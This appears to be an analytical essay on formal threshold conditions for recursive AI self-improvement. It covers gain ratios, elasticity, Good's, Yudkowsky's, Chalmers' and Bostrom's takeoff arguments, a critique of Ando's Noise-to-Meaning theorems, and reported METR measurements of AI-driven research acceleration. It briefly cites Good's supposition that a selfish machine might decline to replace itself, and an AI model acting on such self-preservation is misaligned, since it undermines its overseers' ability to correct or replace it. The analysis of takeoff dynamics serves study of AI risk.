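# When recursive self-improvement starts to compound: formal threshold conditions

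## Self-modification, compounding and what a threshold means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a more capable AI system, which in turn helps to make the next. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the one after it. Progress fades out if the contributions are small, but builds on itself if they are large enough. Researchers usually call the point where this change happens a "threshold", and they have proposed several mathematical conditions for it.

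A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, its weights (the learned numbers that fix how a neural network behaves), its learning rule, or its scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model). Changes to a successor that the system builds also count. Writers disagree about how much of this work the AI must do before the word "recursive" applies. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work. Ord's wider sense is useful here because feedback can start long before people stop being involved.

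A system can modify itself without improving. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that "better" always depends on some evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. The mathematical models require something stricter, a capability metric, which is a function that gives each state of the system a number for how capable it is. A simple example is the share of a set of maths problems that a model solves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name two broader metrics in common use, both of which they consider flawed. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The METR time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time.

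One present-day example is a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up; by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups. The test still illustrates the improvement loop, in which faster training code lets experiments use less compute time, which helps the company build a better model that is better at speeding up code.

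Any step in that loop can slow the whole process. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and human review of that code had become a new bottleneck.

Ord calls the time for one full pass around the loop the "generation time", by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. In Ord's examples, it ranges from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, to months for designing better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), to decades for developing a successor to the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at AI research, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else changes.

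### The gain ratio

The central question for Cunningham and colleagues is how much the capabilities of the next generation of models rise if those of today's models rise by one unit. A toy calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose that a system's first self-modification raises its score by 10 points, and that every point gained in one round produces k further points in the next, where k is the gain ratio.

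With k = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 without reaching it. With k = 1, every round adds 10 points. With k = 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and ten rounds add about 159 points. For any k other than 1, the total after n rounds is 10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

| Gain ratio k | Points added after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
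| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | about 11,600 |

When k is below 1, the ceiling is 10 / (1 − k) points, which is 100 points for k = 0.9 and 1,000 for k = 0.99. So a system that never crosses the threshold may still become far more capable than it was at the start. The value of k may also change. If the easy improvements are made first, k falls from round to round, which is why fuller models use a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder.

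### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI has "started improving itself" might mean any of these:

- The system modifies itself. An activation condition is a rule that says when this happens, whatever the change later does to capability.
- Growth is unbounded: capability eventually passes every finite level, however slowly.
- Gains compound, which means that earlier gains make later gains larger.
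- The growth rate itself rises. Capability grows by a larger percentage per unit of time as it increases, even while outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.
- Capability becomes infinite in finite time. In the model, it passes every finite level before some fixed date, and mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity.

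They sound like stages of one process, but each can hold while the next one fails.

A system can modify itself without its gains compounding. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let an openly available model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 unseen maths problems. But every session starts again from the original weights, so no gain carries over and the gain ratio between sessions is zero. Carrying gains over would not be enough for compounding either. The toy system with k = 0.5 modifies itself in every round, forever, but its total gain never reaches 20 points.

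Growth can also be unbounded without compounding. At k = 1, every round adds 10 points, so the system eventually passes any level even though its gains never increase. Shrinking gains can also add up without limit if they shrink slowly enough. Suppose the rounds add 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. The first two gains are the same as in the k = 0.5 case, but the total passes 20 points in the fourth round and has no ceiling, though it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100.

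Compounding does not make the growth rate rise. If the k = 1.1 system starts at 100 points, its score goes to 110, 121 and then 133.1. The gains get larger, but each is 10 per cent of the previous score, like interest in a savings account at a fixed rate.

Elasticity distinguishes these cases. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, so an elasticity of 0.5 means that one per cent more capability brings about half a per cent more improvement per round. If the gain in each round is the square root of the current score, the elasticity is 0.5. Starting from 100 points, the gains are 10, then 10.5, then 11.0. These gains compound, but the growth rate falls from 10 per cent to 9.5 to 9.1. In the savings-account case the elasticity is 1 and the growth rate is constant. The growth rate rises only when the elasticity is above 1, which is where Cunningham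 and colleagues put their threshold, after adding up all the feedback paths from the current level of technology to its rate of improvement. A system can therefore have a gain ratio above 1 without having an elasticity above 1, as in the square-root example.

Capability can remain finite on every date even if its growth rate keeps rising. In Ord's example, a metric grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. After twelve months of that pattern, the score has multiplied about 310 times and grown by 120 per cent in the last month alone, but it is still finite. If rounds have a fixed length, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they take a year, then six months, then three, and keep halving, infinitely many fit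 into two years, and Ord shows that even a constant gain of 10 points a round then produces a singularity.

Some threshold conditions also assume that the capability metric is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant L times the change in its input. If L = 3, a modification that moves the system by 2 units can move its score by at most 6 points, up or down. The assumption rules out a tiny edit with an enormous effect, and how reasonable that is depends on L. The Rio Times also mentions an experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. If distance is measured by the share of weights edited, L has to be at least about 2,500 points for each per cent of the weights. Because the test's scores stop at 100, an L that large puts almost no limit on the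 effect of large edits.

### Warning, and what speed can reveal

The location of the threshold matters for safety mainly because it affects how much warning people get. After three rounds, the totals are 27 points for k = 0.9, 30 for k = 1 and 33 for k = 1.1. Capability measurements are rough, and a 10% error could make the three indistinguishable. Yet by round fifty, the system with k = 0.9 has stalled just short of 100 points, while the one with k = 1.1 has added more than 11,000. Ord argues more generally that near the threshold, small differences in the feedback determine the outcome, and the available measurements are too noisy to detect them. Ord also argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out.

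Generation time determines how much warning a given number of rounds provides. Ten rounds leave a decade to see the numbers diverge and respond if each takes a year, but only ten months if each takes a month. Cunningham and colleagues worry that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

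A jump in the speed of progress is not a reliable warning sign, because a system can improve quickly even when its feedback is weak. Suppose one system has a first gain of 100 points and k = 0.5, while another has a first gain of 0.1 points and k = 1.1. After ten rounds the first has added almost 200 points and the second 1.6. Anyone watching only speed would worry about the first system, although its gains are shrinking and the second's are growing. The second system's total overtakes the first's in the 56th round.

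Real measurements have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a new method can speed up progress once, whether or not AI contributes to its own development.

Anthropic's internal data provide more direct evidence on feedback. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon metric, studied the data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributed roughly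 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that share very uncertain. It also cautioned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

So the loop exists, and it probably speeds up research considerably. But the figure doesn't show whether the loop has crossed a threshold, because a tool that doubled the speed of research once and then added nothing more would produce much the same figure. To settle the question, we would need to know whether the models Anthropic builds at the doubled pace raise the pace again, and by how much.

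Some safety policies set their thresholds on speed anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the study that Anthropic already appears to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That judgement is about pace, so it can be correct whatever the gain ratio is. Such a rule is well justified because, as Ord notes, a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

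People outside the companies get even less warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report understated the acceleration then under way. The company's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times in an earlier document, and METR's figure was higher because it counted models that the company had not yet released.

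## Good's 1965 argument and its later versions

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences to argue for an intelligence explosion. Most of the paper is about how groups of brain cells might represent meaning, because Good thought that designers would have to understand the brain, or human thought, better before they could build such a machine. As numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

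1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Suppose that people build one.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it concerns only when step 1 comes true.

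Step 3 holds up well. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it is at most as good as the best machine they could ever design. But it is a far better designer than they are, so it could design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The one gap is that a better designer might only produce equally good machines faster or more cheaply.

Step 4 doesn't follow, because one machine can be better than another by any amount, however small. Suppose the cleverest human scores 100 on some capability metric and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 200. It designs a machine that scores 250, and the next three score 275, 287.5 and 293.75. Each gain is half the previous one (a gain ratio of 0.5), so every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 300. All these machines far surpass people, but the first already did at 200, because step 1 defines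 it that way.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the more modest example of an optimising compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run and makes that program faster. If the compiler repeatedly processes its own source code, it might speed itself up by 20 per cent the first time, by 3 per cent the second time, and soon not at all. The faster compiler still contains the same optimisations, so it can only apply them sooner.

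The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that successive improvements do not shrink so fast that their total levels off. Good came closest to such a premise when he judged it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That covers only one step, taken by human designers. Ord notes that even the repetition of the design step is only implicit in Good's argument. Good does write in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, but he then asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Without some guess of that kind, nobody can say how large the later gains would be.

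### Chain reactions

Turing (1950) had already published one candidate for the missing premise, in response to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine has a brief effect and dies away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Turing also compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape and the disturbance fades, but above a critical size it keeps growing.

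In Turing's version, ideas multiply, and the threshold is one new idea for each idea received. Turing thought that most human minds fall below it, that a "smallish proportion" are above it, and that animal minds are very definitely below it. He left open whether a machine could exceed it. A machine wouldn't need superhuman ability to do so, since some people already do. Nor would exceeding it improve the machine, because a supercritical mind turns one idea into a whole theory, but the theory doesn't make the mind any cleverer. Turing offered the comparison as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief" and didn't claim that it was a convincing argument. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed a similar threshold for the complexity of machines that build other machines.

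Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied the same physics to ability itself. Suppose a system uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and so becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls the amount it gets back the return on cognitive reinvestment and compares it to the neutron multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. This k plays the same part as the gain ratio, and the threshold is again k = 1.

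The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, shows how much matters besides the threshold. Enrico Fermi had a rod of neutron-absorbing material pulled out of the pile a few inches at a time. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then flattened out. After the last pull it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The pile's k was only 1.0006. The growth was so slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. The neutrons that fission released at once gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. If those prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

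A system can be above the threshold overall even if its fast loops alone are below it. Suppose each point of capability leads to 0.6 further points through better scaffolds and training code, 0.3 through better pretraining and 0.2 through better chips. The total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, but without the chips it is only 0.9. Growth would compound only as fast as people or machines could produce new chips. A lab that saw its quick software gains die out might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

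Yudkowsky sketches three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because thinking has logarithmic returns. A system that puts 1,000 units of thinking into improving itself gets back ln(1,000), or about 6.908 units. If it adds those to its effort and tries again, it gets 6.915. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy during decades of roughly exponential growth. The "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k well above 1, so that an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories. Yudkowsky doesn't offer Fermi's pile as evidence for any of the three. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, but nobody understands minds as well as he understood uranium.

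### Proportional gains and recalcitrance

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise outright and called it the proportionality thesis. In a later reply to critics, he wrote that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence brings an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If people at 100 points can build a machine at 110, that machine is 10 per cent better than its designers, so it can build one at 121 points, 10 per cent better than the best they could build. The tenth machine in the series reaches 259.

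The thesis requires the elasticity of the successor's intelligence with respect to the designer's to be at least 1. At exactly 1, the growth rate per generation is constant, so the growth rate per year rises only if generations get shorter. Chalmers treats this shortening separately as a "speed explosion", in which faster processors run the designers of the next processors and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before.

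Chalmers lists several ways in which the proportionality thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain and then to 2.5 per cent, in which case the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Or intelligence might not correlate with skill at design. But even if the thesis is false, machines could still end up far above people by a slower route. For example, a series that gains the same number of points in every generation violates the thesis but has no ceiling.

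Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work, so the threshold is reached when the system contributes half of the effort.

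Growth after the crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence, I, increases, so the crossover does not necessarily start an explosion. The table shows the growth that follows from Bostrom's ratio when constant outside effort drives all the improvement, and when the system drives all of it with effort proportional to I.

| Recalcitrance | Constant outside effort | The system's own effort |
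|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Exponential | Infinite in finite time |
| Stays constant | Linear | Exponential |
| Rises as I | Square root of time | Linear |
| Rises as I² | Cube root of time | Square root of time |

Each row's right entry is the same as the left entry of the row above, so handing the work to the system changes the shape of the curve as much as making the problem one step easier. But the growth rate rises over time only in the top right entry. In the bottom row, even a system that does all its own research slows down year after year.

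METR's figures suggest that Anthropic had not reached the crossover by November 2026. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, it is responsible for about 38 per cent of the current pace. That share is as uncertain as the 80 per cent figure used to calculate it, and it leaves out the help AI was already giving at the earlier pace.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

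Bostrom gave a reason for expecting the top row. If machine intelligence doubles every 18 months while outside effort stays roughly constant, its growth is exponential, which only falling recalcitrance produces in the left-hand column. About 26 months after the system's own effort replaced an equal amount of outside effort, intelligence in the model would become infinite.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that growth assumptions like this one are far too strong. Hardware has doubled about every 18 months, but according to Thorstad, each doubling over the past fifty years has added less and less intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising. This seems to me the best objection to Bostrom's argument, but how much it proves depends on how fast recalcitrance has risen. If each doubling had added a fixed amount of intelligence while research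 effort stayed constant, progress would have been linear. That belongs to the second row of the table, and the system's own effort would still turn it into exponential growth. Research effort has in fact grown a great deal, which pushes the estimate further down the table. To rule out compounding altogether, Thorstad would need to show that recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence.

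Thorstad's other main objection is that research has bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast, however clever the AI became. Human code review at Anthropic has already become such a bottleneck. Yudkowsky anticipated this sort of argument. He pointed out that an AI trying to improve can look for a way round whatever is slowing it down, unlike a uranium pile, which doesn't try to push out the rod that absorbs its neutrons. This reply is good where a way round exists, but much weaker if the obstacle is a physical process that simply takes time.

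Luuk (2026) simulated that harder case in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The agents make progress by testing hypotheses, some of which are useless. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. A more intelligent agent therefore wastes fewer tests, but its speed-up over another agent can't exceed the ratio of their β values, so an agent at 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one at 0.1. In a simulated physical domain, where each test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, the speed-up was 8.9. But even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 time units to finish there, compared with 9.4 in the digital domain.

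The cap comes largely from how Luuk set up the simulation. Intelligence affects only the choice of the next hypothesis, so no agent can invent a quicker test or replace a physical experiment with a calculation. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. Still, a large training run is also a test, and researchers who need its result have to wait just as long however clever they are.

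The best evidence on the other side is the history of the human brain. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection was no more effective in the later period, so the problem can't have become drastically harder at that stage. Yudkowsky adds that humans benefited from agriculture, science and computers without being able to use those gains to build bigger or faster brains for themselves, as an AI could. He calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers only one lineage under one kind of search. It counts against a sudden jump in difficulty just below human level, but tells us little about difficulty above that level, where evolution has left no examples.

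*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophers' criticisms, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. This conclusion is consistent with a gain ratio either below or above 1.

### One machine, many skills

Other objections target the earlier steps of Good's argument. Step 1 compares the machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of researchers design modern AI systems together, relying on suppliers and software from the rest of the economy. A machine could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them combined. The economist Robin Hanson has made a version of this point. Yudkowsky's rough description of Hanson's view, which Hanson hadn't confirmed, is that the world economy would contribute far more to AI progress than any one AI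 could contribute to itself. In that case, growth would speed up gradually and across the whole economy. It might still be very fast. Hanson predicted in 1998 that the time world output takes to double would fall to between a month and a year.

The central question in the dispute is how easily improvements spread. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year when Australia's was growing by 3, because a country that is behind can easily import what others have already learned. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans in this way, because humans' genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool, so the gap kept widening. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like the second case, with designs too different for one project to use another's improvements, but conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code.

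Sharing also affects whether a single company or the whole industry crosses the threshold. Suppose ten companies share everything they learn, and each point gained at one leads to 0.11 further points at each of the ten. Each company's own gain ratio is 0.11, well below the threshold of 1, but the industry's ratio is 1.1. If the companies stopped sharing, all ten would stall. Hanson could therefore be right that no single AI explodes, even if the AI industry crosses the threshold.

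Another objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Yampolskiy points out that a general system may improve in one area and get worse in another, which makes it hard to call the new version better. Yudkowsky answers that definitions can't change what happens, and that a system that could work out how to build molecular machines would matter whatever we called it. I think he is right about the danger, but his answer doesn't settle whether the argument works. Steps 2 and 3 need only one skill, the design of AI systems, and a machine could have it while being very bad at other tasks. That skill has to carry over from each generation to the next, so the series ends if a successor is better at everything except design.

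Economists have mostly avoided the problem by measuring something else, often how efficiently an AI system uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers. Ord objects that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. It may be a useful lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes each worker more intelligent, but there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

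Another gap in the argument is that a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good had seen this early on, remarking that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one (Good, 1962). Yudkowsky would set this question aside at first, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more ability, so most systems would have a reason to improve. On this view, it makes sense to ask how fast they could improve before asking whether they would want to.

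### Does the explosion have to wait for human level?

Good's threshold is a level of ability, whereas Turing, Yudkowsky and Chalmers discuss the strength of a feedback. Feedback might be strong in a system far below human level and weak in one far above it. Yet people often treat the arrival of human-level AI as the start of the explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe the explosion as a chain of events that starts from human-level AI.

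Yampolskiy reports a sceptical argument that if self-improvement requires more than human ability to start, no system can reach that level by improving itself. Natural selection can't plan or write code, yet it produced human beings after trying something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, so a great mind doesn't need a great designer. Yudkowsky concludes that Good's condition is sufficient for an explosion but far more than necessary. An AI much less clever than a human computer scientist might compensate by trying many more changes. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas evolution never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation.

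Against this, Yudkowsky considers the possibility that mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. In that case people would have to keep improving the AI until it could do computer science, and it wouldn't contribute much before then. Yudkowsky's upper limit for the starting point of an explosion is a machine with the mind of John von Neumann, running faster and in many parallel copies, because if that couldn't set one off, nothing could. He guesses that the starting point lies somewhere between a better compiler and this machine, which is a very wide range, and says the guess rests mostly on ignorance.

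Past failures are only weak evidence that later attempts will fail. Researchers keep building systems that combine more search with more intelligence than any earlier system, and none had set off an intelligence explosion when Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky suggests Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt after n failures has a 1 in n + 2 chance of success. After twenty failures, that is about 4.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the next twenty attempts succeeds is 49 per cent.

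By late 2026, it is settled that AI can speed up AI research before it reaches Good's level, where a machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Claude Mythos Preview is not at that level, but it is already very good at speeding up training code. Whether such help can compound below human level is a harder question.

AI could also pass human level with no feedback at all. This has to happen in Good's argument, since people build the first ultraintelligent machine. Chess programs overtook the best players because human programmers improved them and chips got faster, and the programs did none of the research. Muehlhauser and Salamon borrow from Chalmers the idea of an "extendible method", a way of building AI that its designers can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. If engineers reach human level with an extendible method, they can keep improving it to go further.

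The two thresholds might still be close together. If Yudkowsky's mice analogy is right, the gain ratio stays near zero until a system can do competent AI research, then climbs steeply, perhaps past 1, as companies run thousands of copies. Watching for human-level research ability would then be a fair substitute for measuring feedback. But it would be misleading if weaker systems can make up for poor judgement by making many attempts, because compounding could begin while those systems still looked much less capable than a good researcher.

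## A trigger for systems that feed on their own output

Turing asked whether an idea put into a machine could set off further ideas. In May 2025, Rintaro Ando of the University of Tokyo tried to turn a similar question into a theorem. Ando's Noise-to-Meaning model describes a system whose output becomes part of its next input, and gives a threshold above which the loop grows without limit. Ando argues that the model covers earlier theories of self-improvement, including Good's, and needs weaker assumptions. The proof is correct, but it shows unbounded growth in the size of the system's memory, not in its ability.

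Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The system draws some noise, n, from its own earlier outputs.
2. An operator Ψ combines the noise with the context C, which is everything the system holds in memory. Ando calls the result a "meaning": m = Ψ(n, C).
3. An update rule U puts the meaning into the context, and the next round starts from the new context, U(C, m).

In a chatbot that talks to itself, the weights never change. The context is the text so far, the noise is the randomness in the chatbot's choice of words, and the meaning is its reply, which the program adds to the text.

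Ando then measures how much each meaning contributes, using an "information-integration measure", Ω. It gives each meaning a non-negative number, which is zero only if the meaning carries no information. Two meanings joined together must score at least the sum of their separate scores, and Ω must be Lipschitz. Ando's candidates for Ω include compression gain, the number of bits a compression program saves on the message, and Φ, a quantity from a theory of consciousness.

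The update rule must be "monotone", which means that the context grows by at least a fixed multiple δ of the information it receives. If ‖C‖ is the size of the context, for example in tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads), then

‖U(C, m)‖ ≥ ‖C‖ + δ × Ω(m).

Ando assumes that whenever the context is larger than the threshold Γ, each new meaning carries at least Γ units of information. Using one number for both is odd, since size may be in tokens and information in bits, but the proof would work just as well with two numbers.

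### What the growth theorem proves

The theorem is that once the context is larger than Γ, it eventually grows past every finite size. Above Γ, each meaning carries at least Γ units of information, so each update adds at least δΓ to the context. The context therefore stays above Γ, and after k rounds it has grown by at least kδΓ.

With Γ = 10, δ = 0.5 and a starting size of 11, the guaranteed sizes are 16, 21, 26 and so on, reaching 511 after 100 rounds. As in the toy system with a gain ratio of 1, this growth is steady and doesn't compound.

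The same assumptions allow faster growth. If the information in each meaning equaled the size of the context, the context would grow by half in every round, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. The theorem also assumes that a large enough memory always leads to informative output, which is the hardest part to establish about a real AI system.

Ando also gives a corollary that limits the number of rounds before the context becomes infinite. With the numbers above, the formula gives one round, but the guaranteed size after that round is only 16. The corollary is wrong because the theorem gives only a finite lower bound on growth, and a loop that adds a finite amount each round is still finite after any finite number of rounds.

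A larger context may also add little or nothing to capability. Suppose a system's score rises by five points each time its context doubles, and the context grows by a fixed amount per round. Each five-point gain then takes about twice as many rounds as the last. If extra text stops helping beyond some length, the score stops rising even though the context keeps growing. The amount of computation grows in either case, because standard language models compare every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons.

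Existing systems suggest that the benefits do run out. Ando lists Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, as a practical example of the loop. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) states that Self-Refine's performance levels off after a few rounds, and cites evidence that models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback. Yet the introduction to *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)* (Ando, 2025), which builds a second model on the first, describes the earlier result as a proof of "unbounded improvement".

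### Below the threshold

A threshold is more useful if it also rules out runaway growth below it. Ando claims to prove that if the context starts at or below Γ, and each update adds at most δ × Ω(m), the context stays at or below Γ forever. If the proof holds, only a context that exceeds Γ could grow without limit.

The proof reverses an implication. Ando assumed that a context above Γ produces meanings with at least Γ units of information, but the proof requires that a context below Γ produces meanings with at most Γ units, and nothing in the model guarantees this.

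The following counterexample satisfies all of Ando's assumptions. Suppose every meaning carries 1 unit of information, Γ = 0.5, δ = 0.2, and each update adds δ × Ω(m). A context that starts at 0.4 grows to 0.6 in the first round, which is already above the threshold, and then keeps growing by 0.2 every round without limit. Adding the missing fact wouldn't fix the proof, because if meanings below the threshold carried 0.5 units, a context of 0.45 would still grow past it, to 0.55.

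So the assumptions guarantee growth above size Γ. Systems below Γ may also grow, so a developer who keeps a system's context below Γ can't be sure it will stay there.

### Loops that change forever without growing

Ando's other main theorem is that the loop never settles. If different noise always produces different meanings, and each round overwrites some fixed part of the context, then no context can stay the same from round to round unless the noise has no randomness left. This proof also has a gap, because an update rule could write the same value whatever the meaning was. Even without the gap, the theorem would show only that the system keeps changing, not that it grows.

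In Ando's own example, the context is one bit, the noise is a random bit, and each round replaces the old bit with the new one. The loop has no fixed point because the bit keeps changing at random. But the bit is always 0 or 1, so the system is no larger after a million rounds than at the start.

A simulation in the paper's appendix has the same problem. Ando offers it as a numerical check of the growth theorem for one, two and four agents. The code sets Γ to 10 and starts the state at 0, then replaces the state in each round with a random 0 or 1. It adds a bonus of 1 only if the state exceeds Γ, which can never happen. Setting Γ to 0 would let the bonus apply, but the state could still only reach 2, because each round discards the old value. The code also has no variable for the number of agents.

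The model isolates the importance of retention. The one-bit system and a chatbot that keeps its whole conversation may both produce new output forever, but only the chatbot accumulates it. Real language models fall in between, because they can read only a limited amount of text at once. When that window is full, some text must be dropped, and the monotone rule stops holding.

### Measuring information by compression

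Ando works out compression gain in more detail than the other measures, using the LZ78 algorithm. Ando claims that LZ78 saves at least one bit on every non-empty message, so that Γ can be as low as 1. If this were true, almost any system would start above the threshold.

No lossless compressor can shorten every message. There are 1,024 different messages of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter ones, even counting the empty message. If a compressor shortened every ten-bit message, at least two would share a compressed version, and nobody could tell which original to restore.

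LZ78 can make a short message longer. It splits the message into blocks, each made of an earlier block plus one new bit, and stores a pointer to the earlier block along with the new bit. *Lempel-Ziv* (Lagarde and Perifel, 2017) gives the example of the 14-bit message 00010110100001, which splits into seven blocks. The new bits take 7 bits, and the pointers take another 14 if each is just long enough to choose among the blocks already available. The compressed message therefore has 21 bits, so its compression gain is zero.

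Ando also claims that the measure is Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that changing one bit of a message changes the gain by at most one. Lagarde and Perifel had already disproved this. Their bounds show that adding one bit to the front of a billion-bit message can raise its compressed size from at most 960,000 to at least 3.8 million. The constant would therefore have to be about 2.8 million, which is too large to be of much use. The example also violates Ando's rule for joined messages, because the bit and the message compress much better separately than together. *The k-bit Sensitivity of LZ77* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found similar failures in the Burrows-Wheeler transform, another compression method.

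The growth theorem still holds, since its proof doesn't use the Lipschitz property or the rule for joined messages. But the theorem needs a measure for which a minimum amount of information per round is plausible, and LZ78 compression gain doesn't automatically guarantee such a minimum.

### Ten rounds with a language model

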